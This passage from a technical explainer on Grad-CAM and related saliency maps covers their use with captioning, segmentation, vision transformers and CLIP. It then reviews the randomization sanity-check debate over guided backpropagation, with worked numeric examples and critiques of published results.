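log P(caption) = Σ_t log P(word t | image, earlier words)

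Grad-CAM's weights are averages of derivatives, so the weights for a sum are the sums of the weights. Before the final ReLU, a caption's map is therefore the sum of the maps for its words, and negative values for one word can cancel positive values for another. If a cell has the value 2 for "kites" and −3 for "beach", the sum is −1 and the ReLU leaves the caption's map blank there, although the cell supported "kites". Words that the network could guess from the earlier words alone contribute little, because their probability hardly depends on the image. Using only a single word's term as the target gives the map for that word.

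In one example, Selvaraju and colleagues computed a map for a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza. The map highlighted both, but not a nearby woman whom the caption left out. They also took captions that another network had written for specific regions of an image and computed maps for them with their own captioning network. The maps highlighted the matching regions, although their network was trained without bounding boxes.

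In visual question answering, a network receives a picture and a question and chooses from a fixed list of answers. The target is the score of one answer. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network with 1,000 possible answers about the colour of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The map for "red" marked the lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

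Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the average rank correlation was 0.136. On this scale, 1 means that both maps rank all regions in the same order, and random maps give 0. They call the network surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions, but the correlation is weak, though above chance. It also measures how plausible the maps are, not how faithful.

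In one of their examples, a network built on AlexNet was asked what a person was hitting. It answered "tennis ball", but its map left out the ball, so it may not have used the part of the image people would look at. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that it answered from context. Painting over the ball and asking the question again would test this.

### Segmentation

A segmentation network produces a score for every class at every pixel, so the user has to choose which pixels to explain. Seg-Grad-CAM adds up the scores of class c over a chosen set of pixels M and uses the sum as the target:

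S = Σ_(u,v)∈M S_c(u, v)

M can be a single pixel, one object or every pixel the network labelled as the class. The rest of the computation is ordinary Grad-CAM. A later method, Seg-XRes-CAM, drops the gradient averaging, much as HiResCAM does for classifiers.

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) point out that the developers of both methods had judged them only by eye. Sakib's team tested versions of both on three pretrained networks and two sets of photographs. For each map, they replaced the highest-ranked 20 per cent of the pixels inside an object with an average colour and measured how far the class's probability fell within the object. They then did the same with the highest-ranked pixels outside it.

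They compared the two gradient methods with a map made by covering the picture region by region and recording the fall in probability. They also tested their own method, which mixes that map with the gradient map. Measured by the fall in probability inside the object, the mixture beat the version without averaging in all 17 runs and the Seg-Grad-CAM version in all 15 runs that included it. The covering map did best, but it had an advantage because it records the same kind of change that the test measures. It was also the least stable when they added noise or changed the brightness, and it is much slower than a gradient map because the network must run again for every region.

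Their results for pixels outside the object are harder to interpret. With one network, DeepLabV3, covering the pixels that the unaveraged gradient map ranked highest outside the object changed the probability inside it by up to about 2.6 times its original value, averaged over a run. A probability can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so in some pictures it must have risen sharply. The objects' outlines came from human labels, so the network may have missed some of these objects. Its original probability there would then be close to zero, and even a small rise would be a very large relative change.

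### Turning a transformer's tokens into a grid

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has no convolutional feature maps after that step. The common model ViT-B/16 divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 by 14 patches and represents each one by a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any place in the image. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step adds information from the other tokens to each token, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens. A final linear layer computes the class scores from the class token.

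Grad-CAM needs a grid, so the program drops the class token and puts the patches back in their original places:

```
T = tokens at the chosen layer            # 197 x 768
T = T without its first row               # 196 x 768, class token removed
T = reshape T to 14 x 14 x 768            # patches run row by row
T = move the last dimension to the front  # 768 feature maps of 14 x 14
do the same with the gradients, then compute Grad-CAM as usual
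```

The 768 positions in a token now serve as the feature maps. The numbers depend on the model. The code in *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* handles a model with 145 tokens, which form a 12 by 12 grid after the code removes the class token. DeiT adds another token for training, so the program has to remove two. Swin transformers have no class token, and the 49 tokens at the end of the base model form a 7 by 7 grid.

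Forgetting to drop the class token usually causes an error, because 197 tokens cannot be reshaped into a 14 × 14 grid. Dropping the last token instead of the first is worse because the program runs normally but shifts every value one patch to the right, and values at the end of a row wrap around to the start of the next.

### Why the last block's output gives a blank map

For a convolutional network, one takes the last layer that still has a grid. The same habit fails on a transformer whose classifier reads only the class token. Let z₀ be the class token after the last block and z₁ to z₁₉₆ the patch tokens. The class score is

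S_c = w_c · norm(z₀) + b_c

where norm rescales each token separately. The patch tokens do not appear in this formula, so changing them cannot change the score:

∂S_c/∂z_i = 0 for i = 1, …, 196

Grad-CAM's weights are then all zero, and so is the map. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, part of the documentation for the image model library MMPretrain, warns against this layer for the same reason.

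After the attention step in the last block, the model processes each token separately, so patch tokens can affect the score only through that step. Grad-CAM therefore has to take the gradient before the attention step. The usual choice is the output of the normalization layer (`norm1` in many programs) just before it. When a transformer's classifier averages the patch tokens instead, as in Swin, the last block's output does affect the score and Grad-CAM can use it.

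For example, suppose there are only two patches and each token is a single number. The class token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2, and the class score is twice the weighted sum. If we hold these attention weights fixed and ignore the remaining steps, the gradients are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for patch 1 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for patch 2. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.8. If both patches have the value 1, they come out equally bright, although patch 1 contributed three times as much to the score. Averaging has removed the difference in the class token's attention to the two patches.

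Some programs avoid the blank map by taking the weights from the gradient at the class token and applying them to the patch tokens. A map made this way at the last block's output can't show what raised the score, because the patch tokens there don't affect the score. Cheng (2025) makes the related point that the other tokens in the last layer remain untrained because only the class token goes to the classifier.

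### Over a hundred maps for one picture

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a transformer block where the "feature maps" can be taken, including the normalized tokens, the attention weights and the block's output. The Grad-CAM weights can come from the patch tokens or the class token. With 12 blocks, these choices alone give 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 maps for one picture and one class.

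Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last block. They do not say which map is right, and one picture would not be enough to tell. An author who tries several versions can easily end up showing the one that looks best.

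Most papers do not give enough detail to tell which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, drawn from selected computer vision and machine learning outlets. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work whose method they followed. Another 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. To reproduce such a map, a reader needs to know the block, the place within it, the target, the source of the weights and how the class token was handled.

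### How Grad-CAM performs on transformers

Grad-CAM can do badly even at the recommended layer. Khadka and colleagues tested several methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the tokens from the first normalization layer of the last block. They masked each photograph with its heatmap and measured the average drop, the share of the network's confidence that was lost, so a lower number is better.

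| Method | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.153 | 0.191 | 0.785 |
| LayerCAM | 0.198 | 0.299 | 0.947 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.192 | 0.241 | 0.562 |
| Score-CAM | 0.165 | 0.168 | 0.153 |
| DD-CAM | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.083 |

Differences in how much of the picture the heatmaps leave visible don't seem to explain Grad-CAM's result, although leaving less visible would also cause a larger drop. The maps highlighted similar amounts on both kinds of network. By Khadka and colleagues' measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.230 on the transformers and 0.252 on the first group of convolutional networks.

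Averaging can't be the whole explanation either, because LayerCAM does not average and did even worse. LayerCAM also removes negative gradients, which is riskier on a transformer. Feature maps in a convolutional network usually come from a ReLU and have no negative values, but normalized tokens can be negative. A negative gradient multiplied by a negative value is evidence for the class, and LayerCAM discards it.

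On transformers, Khadka and colleagues' method, DD-CAM, removes patches instead of feature maps. They tested it only against other CAM methods, so the table doesn't show how it performs against methods designed for attention.

Attention rollout, the best known of those, multiplies the attention weights of successive blocks to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes it as empirically motivated, without a theoretical justification. Rollout also uses no class score, so it gives the same map for every class. Newer methods such as Grad-SAM and GMAR fix this by weighting the attention by gradients for a chosen class.

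*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares rollout with Grad-CAM on a small transformer that classifies defects on semiconductor wafers. It tests each map by removing pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest. The deletion score is lower when the network's confidence falls faster. Rollout scored 0.221, Grad-CAM 0.492, and removing pixels in random order 0.480.

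The paper attributes Grad-CAM's result to using a method for convolutional networks on a transformer, but a simpler reason may be that the map was blank. The maps came from "the last Transformer encoder layer". If that means the layer's output, and the classifier reads only the class token, the gradients at the patch tokens would be zero. A blank map ranks the pixels arbitrarily, so its score would also be close to random. However, Grad-CAM scored no better on the paper's convolutional networks (0.495 to 0.525), so the problem may lie partly in the wafer images or the test.

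Rollout did not have the same advantage on photographs of defective industrial products from the MVTec dataset, where attention from the last layer did worst and rollout was only somewhat better. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the network's output, beat both. In Cheng's examples, Grad-CAM missed the target regions, while raw attention and rollout could not distinguish one target from another.

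### CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It has no fixed set of classes, so the target for Grad-CAM is the similarity between the image and a text the user writes. Eshghi and colleagues warn that such maps depend on the wording of the text.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) uses Grad-CAM to study why CLIP sometimes attaches a colour or shape to the wrong object. For a picture of geometric shapes and the text "a green circle", the map marked the green circle, which the paper counts as a success. This map alone can't show that the word "green" mattered, because the map for "a red circle" might mark the same circle. A map computed from the difference between the image's similarities to the two texts would show only what favours one text over the other. The paper compares the maps only as pictures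 and gives no score for how often they are right.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, 2026) attributes some of the marking in the wrong places to meaning that different texts share, and changes the text's representation before computing the map. It also lists alternatives for transformers: LeGrad, which follows gradients to the patch representations inside the network, and a method by Chefer and colleagues, which combines attention weights with their gradients.

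Other vision-language models mix text and image inside the network through cross-attention, in which each word takes in information from the image patches. The output of this step has one token per word, so it can't be reshaped into a picture. The attention weights still can, because they contain one value for every pair of word and patch. Wall and colleagues describe how to make a map for a single word j:

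L_j(i) = ReLU( Σ_h α_hj · a_h(j, i) )

Here a_h(j, i) is the weight that attention head h gives to patch i for word j. The factor α_hj is the gradient of the target with respect to those weights, averaged over all patches. The target can be the model's score for whether the text matches the image. Averaging keeps more spatial information here than it does for tokens, because the attention weights differ from patch to patch.

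In the BLIP model, Wall and colleagues found that the marked regions changed considerably with the word and the layer. A word's gradients can vanish in the later layers if the model computes its score from a class token on the text side, for the same reason as in an image classifier. In that case, Wall and colleagues take α from the class token's gradients and keep the chosen word's attention weights. The map then shows where that word's attention went in the heads that mattered for the score, even if the word had no effect on the score at that layer.

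## Testing whether a map depends on what the network learned

A saliency map is supposed to explain a trained network, so it should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in 2018. One randomizes a trained network's weights, and the other trains a second network on shuffled labels. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Other researchers have since explained the failure and disputed how much it proves.

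### How the two tests work

The weight test starts at the class scores and works down towards the image:

```
M0 = map for one image and one class, from the trained network
for each layer, from the last to the first:
    replace the layer's weights with random numbers
    M = map for the same image and the same class
    record how similar M is to M0
```

Each step randomizes one more layer, until the whole network is random. The first step randomizes the last layer, which computes the class scores, so it already ruins the predictions. A map that explains the predictions should therefore change at the first step.

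In a second version of the test, the program randomizes one layer, compares the maps, and restores the trained weights before randomizing the next layer. This shows which layers a map depends on, whereas in the top-down version a change may come from any of the layers randomized so far.

The label test compares two networks of the same design, one trained on the correct labels and the other on labels shuffled at random among the training images. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of its training images, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images it did no better than guessing. If both networks give the same map for an image, the map doesn't depend on the relation between images and labels. Both networks have trained weights, so the odd behaviour of random weights can't explain the result.

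| Network | Images | What Adebayo and colleagues randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ImageNet photographs | weights, block by block in 17 steps |
| Small convolutional network | handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion MNIST) | weights; labels |
| Network with only fully connected layers | the same two sets | weights; labels |
| Inception v4 | X-rays for estimating a child's bone age | all weights at once |

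The random weights came from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. In Inception v3, the randomization also included the biases and the variables of batch normalization, which rescales activations between layers.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with several measures. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and compares the rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in the two maps. The last measure summarises the directions of the edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels and correlates the summaries between the maps.

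They calculated the rank correlation both with signs and with absolute values, and the choice can reverse the result. If randomization turns a map with the values (3, −2, 1) into (−3, 2, −1), the correlation is −1 with signs and 1 with absolute values. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that randomizing the last layer sometimes changed only the sign of a map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass a relevance score backward instead of a derivative. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

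Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise to find out what counts as a low value. All four values were within 0.002 of zero. Two maps of the same photograph can easily score higher than this, though, because they usually share some of its outlines even if the networks that produced them have little in common.

### The results and a bug

Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same. For the bone X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues could hardly distinguish a guided map made with the trained Inception v4 from one made with completely random weights.

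Grad-CAM did not pass by every similarity measure. Its maps also stayed similar to the original when measured by SSIM, probably because they are smooth and often blank over large areas, so many of the small windows SSIM compares look alike whatever the network has learned. A paper that reports only one measure can therefore make Grad-CAM look better or worse than it would by another.

Grad-CAM responds to the last layer because Inception v3 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Grad-CAM's weights for the last feature maps are therefore that linear layer's weights, up to a constant factor. In the earlier example with two feature maps, the weights 1 and −0.5 gave the map [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. If random weights of −0.5 and 1 replace them, the map becomes [[0, 3], [0, 0]], which marks only a cell that was blank before.

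The first published results for guided backpropagation were partly wrong. Sixt and colleagues got different guided maps from those Adebayo and colleagues had published, and confirmed a bug in the earlier code. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. Adebayo and colleagues reran the guided backpropagation experiments for a November 2020 revision of their paper and kept their conclusions.

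The correction removes the strongest form of the claim, that a guided map ignores all the weights, but the claim about the upper layers doesn't depend on the faulty code. Sixt's team used a separate software package to randomize the last layer of VGG-16 and found that the guided maps stayed the same.

### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no training data or network, so randomizing a network can't affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues compared that output with saliency maps and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. They warn that viewers are prone to confirmation bias when judging such maps, because an object's edges often coincide with what seems relevant to its class.

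They also offered a small network in which one can see where the edges come from. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Let w_kl be the filter's weights, and let a_ij be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient for a pixel is:

∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl, with k and l running from −1 to 1

This formula includes the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs around the pixel, but not the pixel values. The pattern and the gradient are the same throughout an evenly lit area. The pattern changes near an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

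A gradient map can show where the brightness changes even when the filter has learned nothing. For example, an untrained filter with the weights −2 and 1, applied to a row of six pixels, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, gives −1, −1, 2, −4 and −4 at its five positions. Only the middle position is active, so the gradient is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0), which marks the two pixels at the edge. The opposite filter, with the weights 2 and −1, is also untrained and is active everywhere except in the middle. Its gradient for the four inner pixels is (1, −1, 2, 1), which differs from 1 only at the two edge pixels.

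Guided backpropagation and the input gradient give the same map for this network because all the signals that reach its ReLUs are positive, so we can't use it to explain why guided backpropagation failed and the input gradient passed. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle "perhaps" applies to stacked layers.

Guided maps from trained networks also differ from edge pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared guided maps from VGG-16 with the output of an edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from the pixel itself. The pictures looked very similar at first glance, but the guided maps left out parts of the background that the detector marked.

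### Why a guided map resembles the image

Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. Their proof concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c.

Consider a single patch y of the image. A filter w is active there if w · y is positive, so every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. At right angles to the patch, the active filters point in all directions equally often, and these parts cancel on average. Only the part along the patch is left:

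E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) · y/‖y‖

The backward pass multiplies each active filter by the signal from the layer above and sums the results. For the ordinary gradient, these signals are positive as often as negative, so the sum averages to zero and the map is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, whose average contribution is c/√(2π). The sum is therefore roughly a copy of the patch, multiplied by N · c²/(2π) and divided by the patch's length. Overlapping copies add up to the whole image.

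An example with a two-pixel patch, (1, 0), shows the effect of each rule. Eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions, at 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and so on from the patch. For class A, the signals from above alternate between −1 and 1 around the circle, starting with −1. For class B, every sign is reversed.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1.08) | (0, −1.08) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
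| Guided backpropagation | (1.31, 0.54) | (1.31, −0.54) |

The two classes have opposite weights, so their gradients point in opposite directions, and both are at right angles to the patch. Both guided results still lie within 22.5 degrees of the patch, and they would be closer with more filters and random signals. The deconvnet ignores which filters are active, so filters that point away from the patch cancel those that point towards it. Nie and colleagues prove that the deconvnet gives noise in their untrained network too. They add that max pooling restores the missing information because it usually selects active units, so the deconvnet then also produces a recognisable image, though with texture-like artefacts.

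The theorem requires many filters, and more of them when each filter has more inputs. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which have 27 inputs, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. The theorem also assumes that all patches have a similar length ‖y‖. Where they don't, dividing by the length makes a faint patch as strong as a bright one, so the reconstruction changes the contrast.

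Their experiments agree with the theory. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet gave noise. When each hidden unit was connected to all the pixels, every method gave only noise. On a smaller version of the photograph, 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 of these fully connected units reproduced the cat less well than 64 convolutional filters. Each fully connected unit has 12,288 inputs, while a 7 by 7 colour filter has 147, so the small filters of a convolutional network partly explain why guided maps look so good.

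### From random weights to trained ones

Training breaks the theorem's assumptions, because trained filters no longer point in all directions. Nie and colleagues expect such filters to ignore some patches entirely. For example, a first layer that has learned to detect edges removes patches without edges. A guided map of a trained network is then a partial reconstruction, without the patches the convolutional layers don't respond to.

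They also propose a reason why the chosen class makes so little difference. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers feed a fully connected layer with thousands of units. If a guided pass from any one of these units gives nearly the same picture, the map for a class is a weighted sum of nearly identical pictures. The guided rule allows only positive weights in this sum, so normalization removes almost everything that depended on the class.

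The evidence that this condition holds is weak. Nie and colleagues plotted the weights of two units and found similar histograms, but a histogram doesn't show the position of each weight. Units with the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms but respond to opposite patterns. The claim that all units give nearly the same picture therefore rests on the maps themselves.

Those maps support it fairly well. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for input gradients than for guided backpropagation, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The input-gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

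In another experiment, they loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The guided map showed less of the background as more convolutional layers had trained weights. Once all the convolutional groups had them, loading trained weights into the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. They then randomized one layer at a time in an otherwise trained network. A random first layer blurred the map, a random layer in the third group left much of the background in, and a random layer in the fifth group left the map clean.

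This explains the result of the top-down test. The test first randomizes the fully connected layers, which barely affect a guided map. The early convolutional layers do affect the map, but the test randomizes them last.

### Backward passes that converge to one direction

Sixt and colleagues offer a different explanation for a group of related methods, including a common version of LRP. A backward pass through several layers multiplies the signal by one matrix per layer, and these methods use only matrices without negative entries. Under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices maps every starting signal to nearly the same direction.

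We can apply the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] repeatedly to (1, 0), the starting signal for one class, and to (0, 1), the starting signal for another. The cosine of the angle between the two results measures how similar their directions are, and it equals 1 when the directions are the same.

| Layers passed | Signal that started as (1, 0) | Signal that started as (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
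| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three layers, dividing each map by its largest value gives (1, 0.93) and (0.93, 1). A viewer could hardly tell them apart, even though the starting signals had nothing in common. The last layer has almost no influence on the maps, although it determines which class the network predicts.

The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product then approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every signal in the same direction, so only the length and possibly the sign of the output depend on the signal.

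Negative entries can prevent this convergence, but they don't always. Repeatedly applying the matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] keeps the two signals at right angles. Repeatedly applying [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] sends them in nearly opposite directions, so the two maps look alike once the program takes absolute values. Similarly, Sixt and colleagues found that in practice, versions of LRP that include some negative contributions still converged.

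### How far the proof covers guided backpropagation

The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, whose matrices are the layers' own weights, many of which are negative. The guided rule also makes the backward pass non-linear, so the method isn't a simple product of matrices. For example, if signals of 3 and −1 reach an active ReLU in separate passes, the rule lets through 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but if they arrive together, it lets through 2. Sixt and colleagues say that the extra ReLU leads to a different failure, and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

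To test guided backpropagation and other methods with modified rules, they started backward passes from two random signals at a high layer and recorded the cosine between the two signals at each layer on the way down. They did this five times for each of 200 ImageNet images, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The cosine rose to at least 0.99 for guided backpropagation and all the other methods with modified rules, except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the image. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When they removed that interaction, the signals converged for DeepLIFT too.

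They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The SSIM of the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. This comparison is a small randomization test, because each class has its own weights in the last layer and choosing another class replaces one set of weights with another.

Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it uses the ordinary gradient. In Guided Grad-CAM, randomizing the last layer can move the bright region, but the fine lines within any region stay nearly the same because they come from the guided backpropagation map.

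Sixt and colleagues suggest why users hadn't noticed the problem. There is usually no correct map to compare with, so users can mistake a fault in the map for odd behavior by the network. Standard image sets also show one kind of object per picture, which hides the fact that a map doesn't depend on the class. They add that the problem may not matter much for some tasks. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, they argue, small local features are enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no competing evidence for another class.

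### Pictures with only one thing to mark

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the pictures as well as the method. An MNIST image is a white digit on a black background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one also responds mostly to the digit because there is nothing else in the picture. The two networks' maps can therefore agree even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs could have a similar effect because they often show one centred object.

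They express this in terms of causes. The task determines what the network learns, and it also determines which images the tester uses. A comparison on one task therefore mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the images. Their remedy is to average over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t ( S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ) · P(t | x)

S is the map for image x, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The method passes if Λ(x) clearly differs from zero.

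One added task was to tell complete digits from digits whose lower half had been deleted, and half of its images are complete. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, a complete digit has a probability of 2/3 of coming from the ordinary task and 1/3 of coming from the new one. The guided map hardly differs between the trained and random networks on the ordinary task, so its average over the two tasks depends on the new one. On the new task, the trained and random networks gave clearly different maps.

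Two further experiments used pictures with more than one object. In the first, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the MNIST digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy. The guided maps marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In the second experiment, they joined a photograph from one group of five ImageNet classes to a photograph from a second group, and always took the label from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77 per cent accuracy. For an espresso next to another object, the guided map of the fine-tuned network marked only the espresso. The maps from a random ResNet-18 and from one that had not been fine-tuned marked both objects.

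Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer input gradients to guided backpropagation. They also suspect that the requirement is too weak to separate the existing methods.

Their experiments show that training can change a guided map a great deal, but not that the map responds to the upper layers. They compared whole networks, so the change could have come from the convolutional layers, where a network can learn to filter out a baboon if its task never requires detecting one. Nie and colleagues' theory predicts that such an object will fade from the map. It also predicts that two objects will both remain if the network needs features of each, as when it must recognise cats in some pictures and dogs in others. Selvaraju and colleagues found nearly the same guided map for the cat and dog classes with such a network.

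The average also makes the test easy to pass. A method can pass because its map changes on an invented task, even if its map for an ordinary ImageNet classifier stays the same when the last layer is randomized.

### A study that found dependence on the weights

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, could not reproduce the failure. They used guided backpropagation to compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, meaning networks trained on images with small worst-case disturbances. The comparison would be pointless if the maps did not depend on the weights, so they tested this on random, ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The maps differed visibly between the three kinds of network.

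The guided maps showed fine textures, such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing, for the ordinary ResNet-50, but strong outlines without the texture for the adversarially trained one. Separate accuracy tests supported this difference between the networks. The ordinary network was more accurate on normal ImageNet photographs (75.8 per cent against 71.5), but the adversarially trained network was more accurate when the photographs' textures were replaced with those of paintings (11.1 per cent against 6.9).

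The study and the corrected randomization results are compatible. Itazuri and colleagues changed all the weights at once, including those in the early convolutional layers that affect a guided map most. They judged the maps by eye and didn't randomize the network layer by layer, so their result doesn't show how randomizing only the last layer affects the maps. They also accept that guided maps are not class-discriminative, which didn't matter for their purpose.

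Itazuri and colleagues also explain why a random network can give a readable map. In an experiment they cite, Noroozi and colleagues left the convolutional layers of AlexNet random and trained only the fully connected ones. The network still classified 12 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Random filters preserve much of the picture, so an outline of the object in a random network's map does not necessarily mean the method is flawed. They therefore recommend comparing a guided map with one from another network instead of interpreting it alone.

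### What top-down randomization leaves in place

Binder and colleagues raised a different problem in 2023. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) summarises their argument that randomizing from the top down is likely to preserve the scale of the activations, so large activations still contribute strongly.

Suppose two units in a trained layer have activations of 10 and 0.1, and the trained weights above them are replaced with random weights of 0.5 and −0.8. The units then contribute 5 and −0.08 to the new score. With almost any random weights of similar size, the first unit would contribute far more than the second. A method that measured contributions perfectly would mark the first unit both before and after the randomization, at least in a map of absolute values. The two maps should therefore be somewhat similar,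 because the randomized network still depends on the same strong features.

This makes the degree of similarity a poor basis for ranking methods. The input gradient may change more than another method partly because it is noisier. Binder and colleagues also found that randomization tests rank methods in an order that conflicts with the order from tests that cover parts of the image. Their criticism doesn't explain away guided backpropagation's failure in the comparison between classes, because that comparison involves no randomization and the correct maps for a cat and a dog should differ.

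### Do guided maps show the information a network uses?

Zheng and colleagues accept that guided maps resemble the image, but they interpret the resemblance differently from Nie's team. In their view, a guided map displays the input information that the network uses for its decision, rather than scoring the pixels. They measure the resemblance by the cosine between the map and the image, which they call alignment.

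Their argument follows the signal through one layer. Let A_j be the activation of unit j and r_j the backward signal that reaches it. With the ordinary gradient rule and no bias terms, the dot product of the signal and the activations below the layer is Σ_j A_j r_j. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so every negative r_j lowers this sum or leaves it unchanged. Guided backpropagation removes those terms, which raises the sum and tends to bring the signal closer to the activations below. At the first layer, the values below are the image.

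This effect can be strong. In the small two-class network used to test the guided rule, the cosine between the input and the guided map is 0.95 for either class, compared with 0.14 and −0.47 for the gradients. Zheng and colleagues also prove a version of Nie's theorem for an untrained network with one hidden layer. Their proof requires weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, but the weights don't have to be normally distributed. The result covers several methods that filter out negative contributions.

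Their interpretation fits the experiments better than Nie and colleagues' statement that guided maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Training determines which patches the convolutional layers remove, and the decision can depend only on what those layers output. But "used for the decision" is too strong, because a pattern can pass through all the convolutional layers and then lower the chosen class's score or have no effect on it. The dog in a guided map for "tiger cat" is information that the network extracted, but it didn't necessarily raise the cat's score.

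### What a failure and a pass establish

If a map stays the same when only the last layer's weights are randomized, it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. This is true regardless of why the map didn't change, as long as the image contains something that should count differently for different classes. The map can still be useful for studying earlier layers. Guided backpropagation, for example, can show which details the convolutional layers preserve, or how two networks differ in what they preserve.

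Passing the test establishes much less. A faithful map must depend on the network's weights, but a map can depend on them in the wrong way. For example, a program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a map. The noise would change completely with every randomized layer, but it would explain nothing. Grad-CAM also passes, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it marks parts of a picture that cannot affect the output. Sixt and colleagues mention that Viering and colleagues could alter Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily by only slightly changing the network's architecture.

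A first test can compare the maps for two classes that are both visible in the picture, which requires no change to the network. The next step is to randomize only the last layer and check that the class scores change. The colour scale and the treatment of signs should stay the same throughout, and the maps from before and after randomization should be for the same class.

A second network of the same design, trained from different random weights to do the same task equally well, provides a better standard than noise. The similarity between its map and the original map shows how much similarity to expect from networks that have learned similar things. If the randomized network's map is just as similar to the original, the comparison gives no evidence that the map depends on training.

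## Measuring whether a map shows what the network relied on

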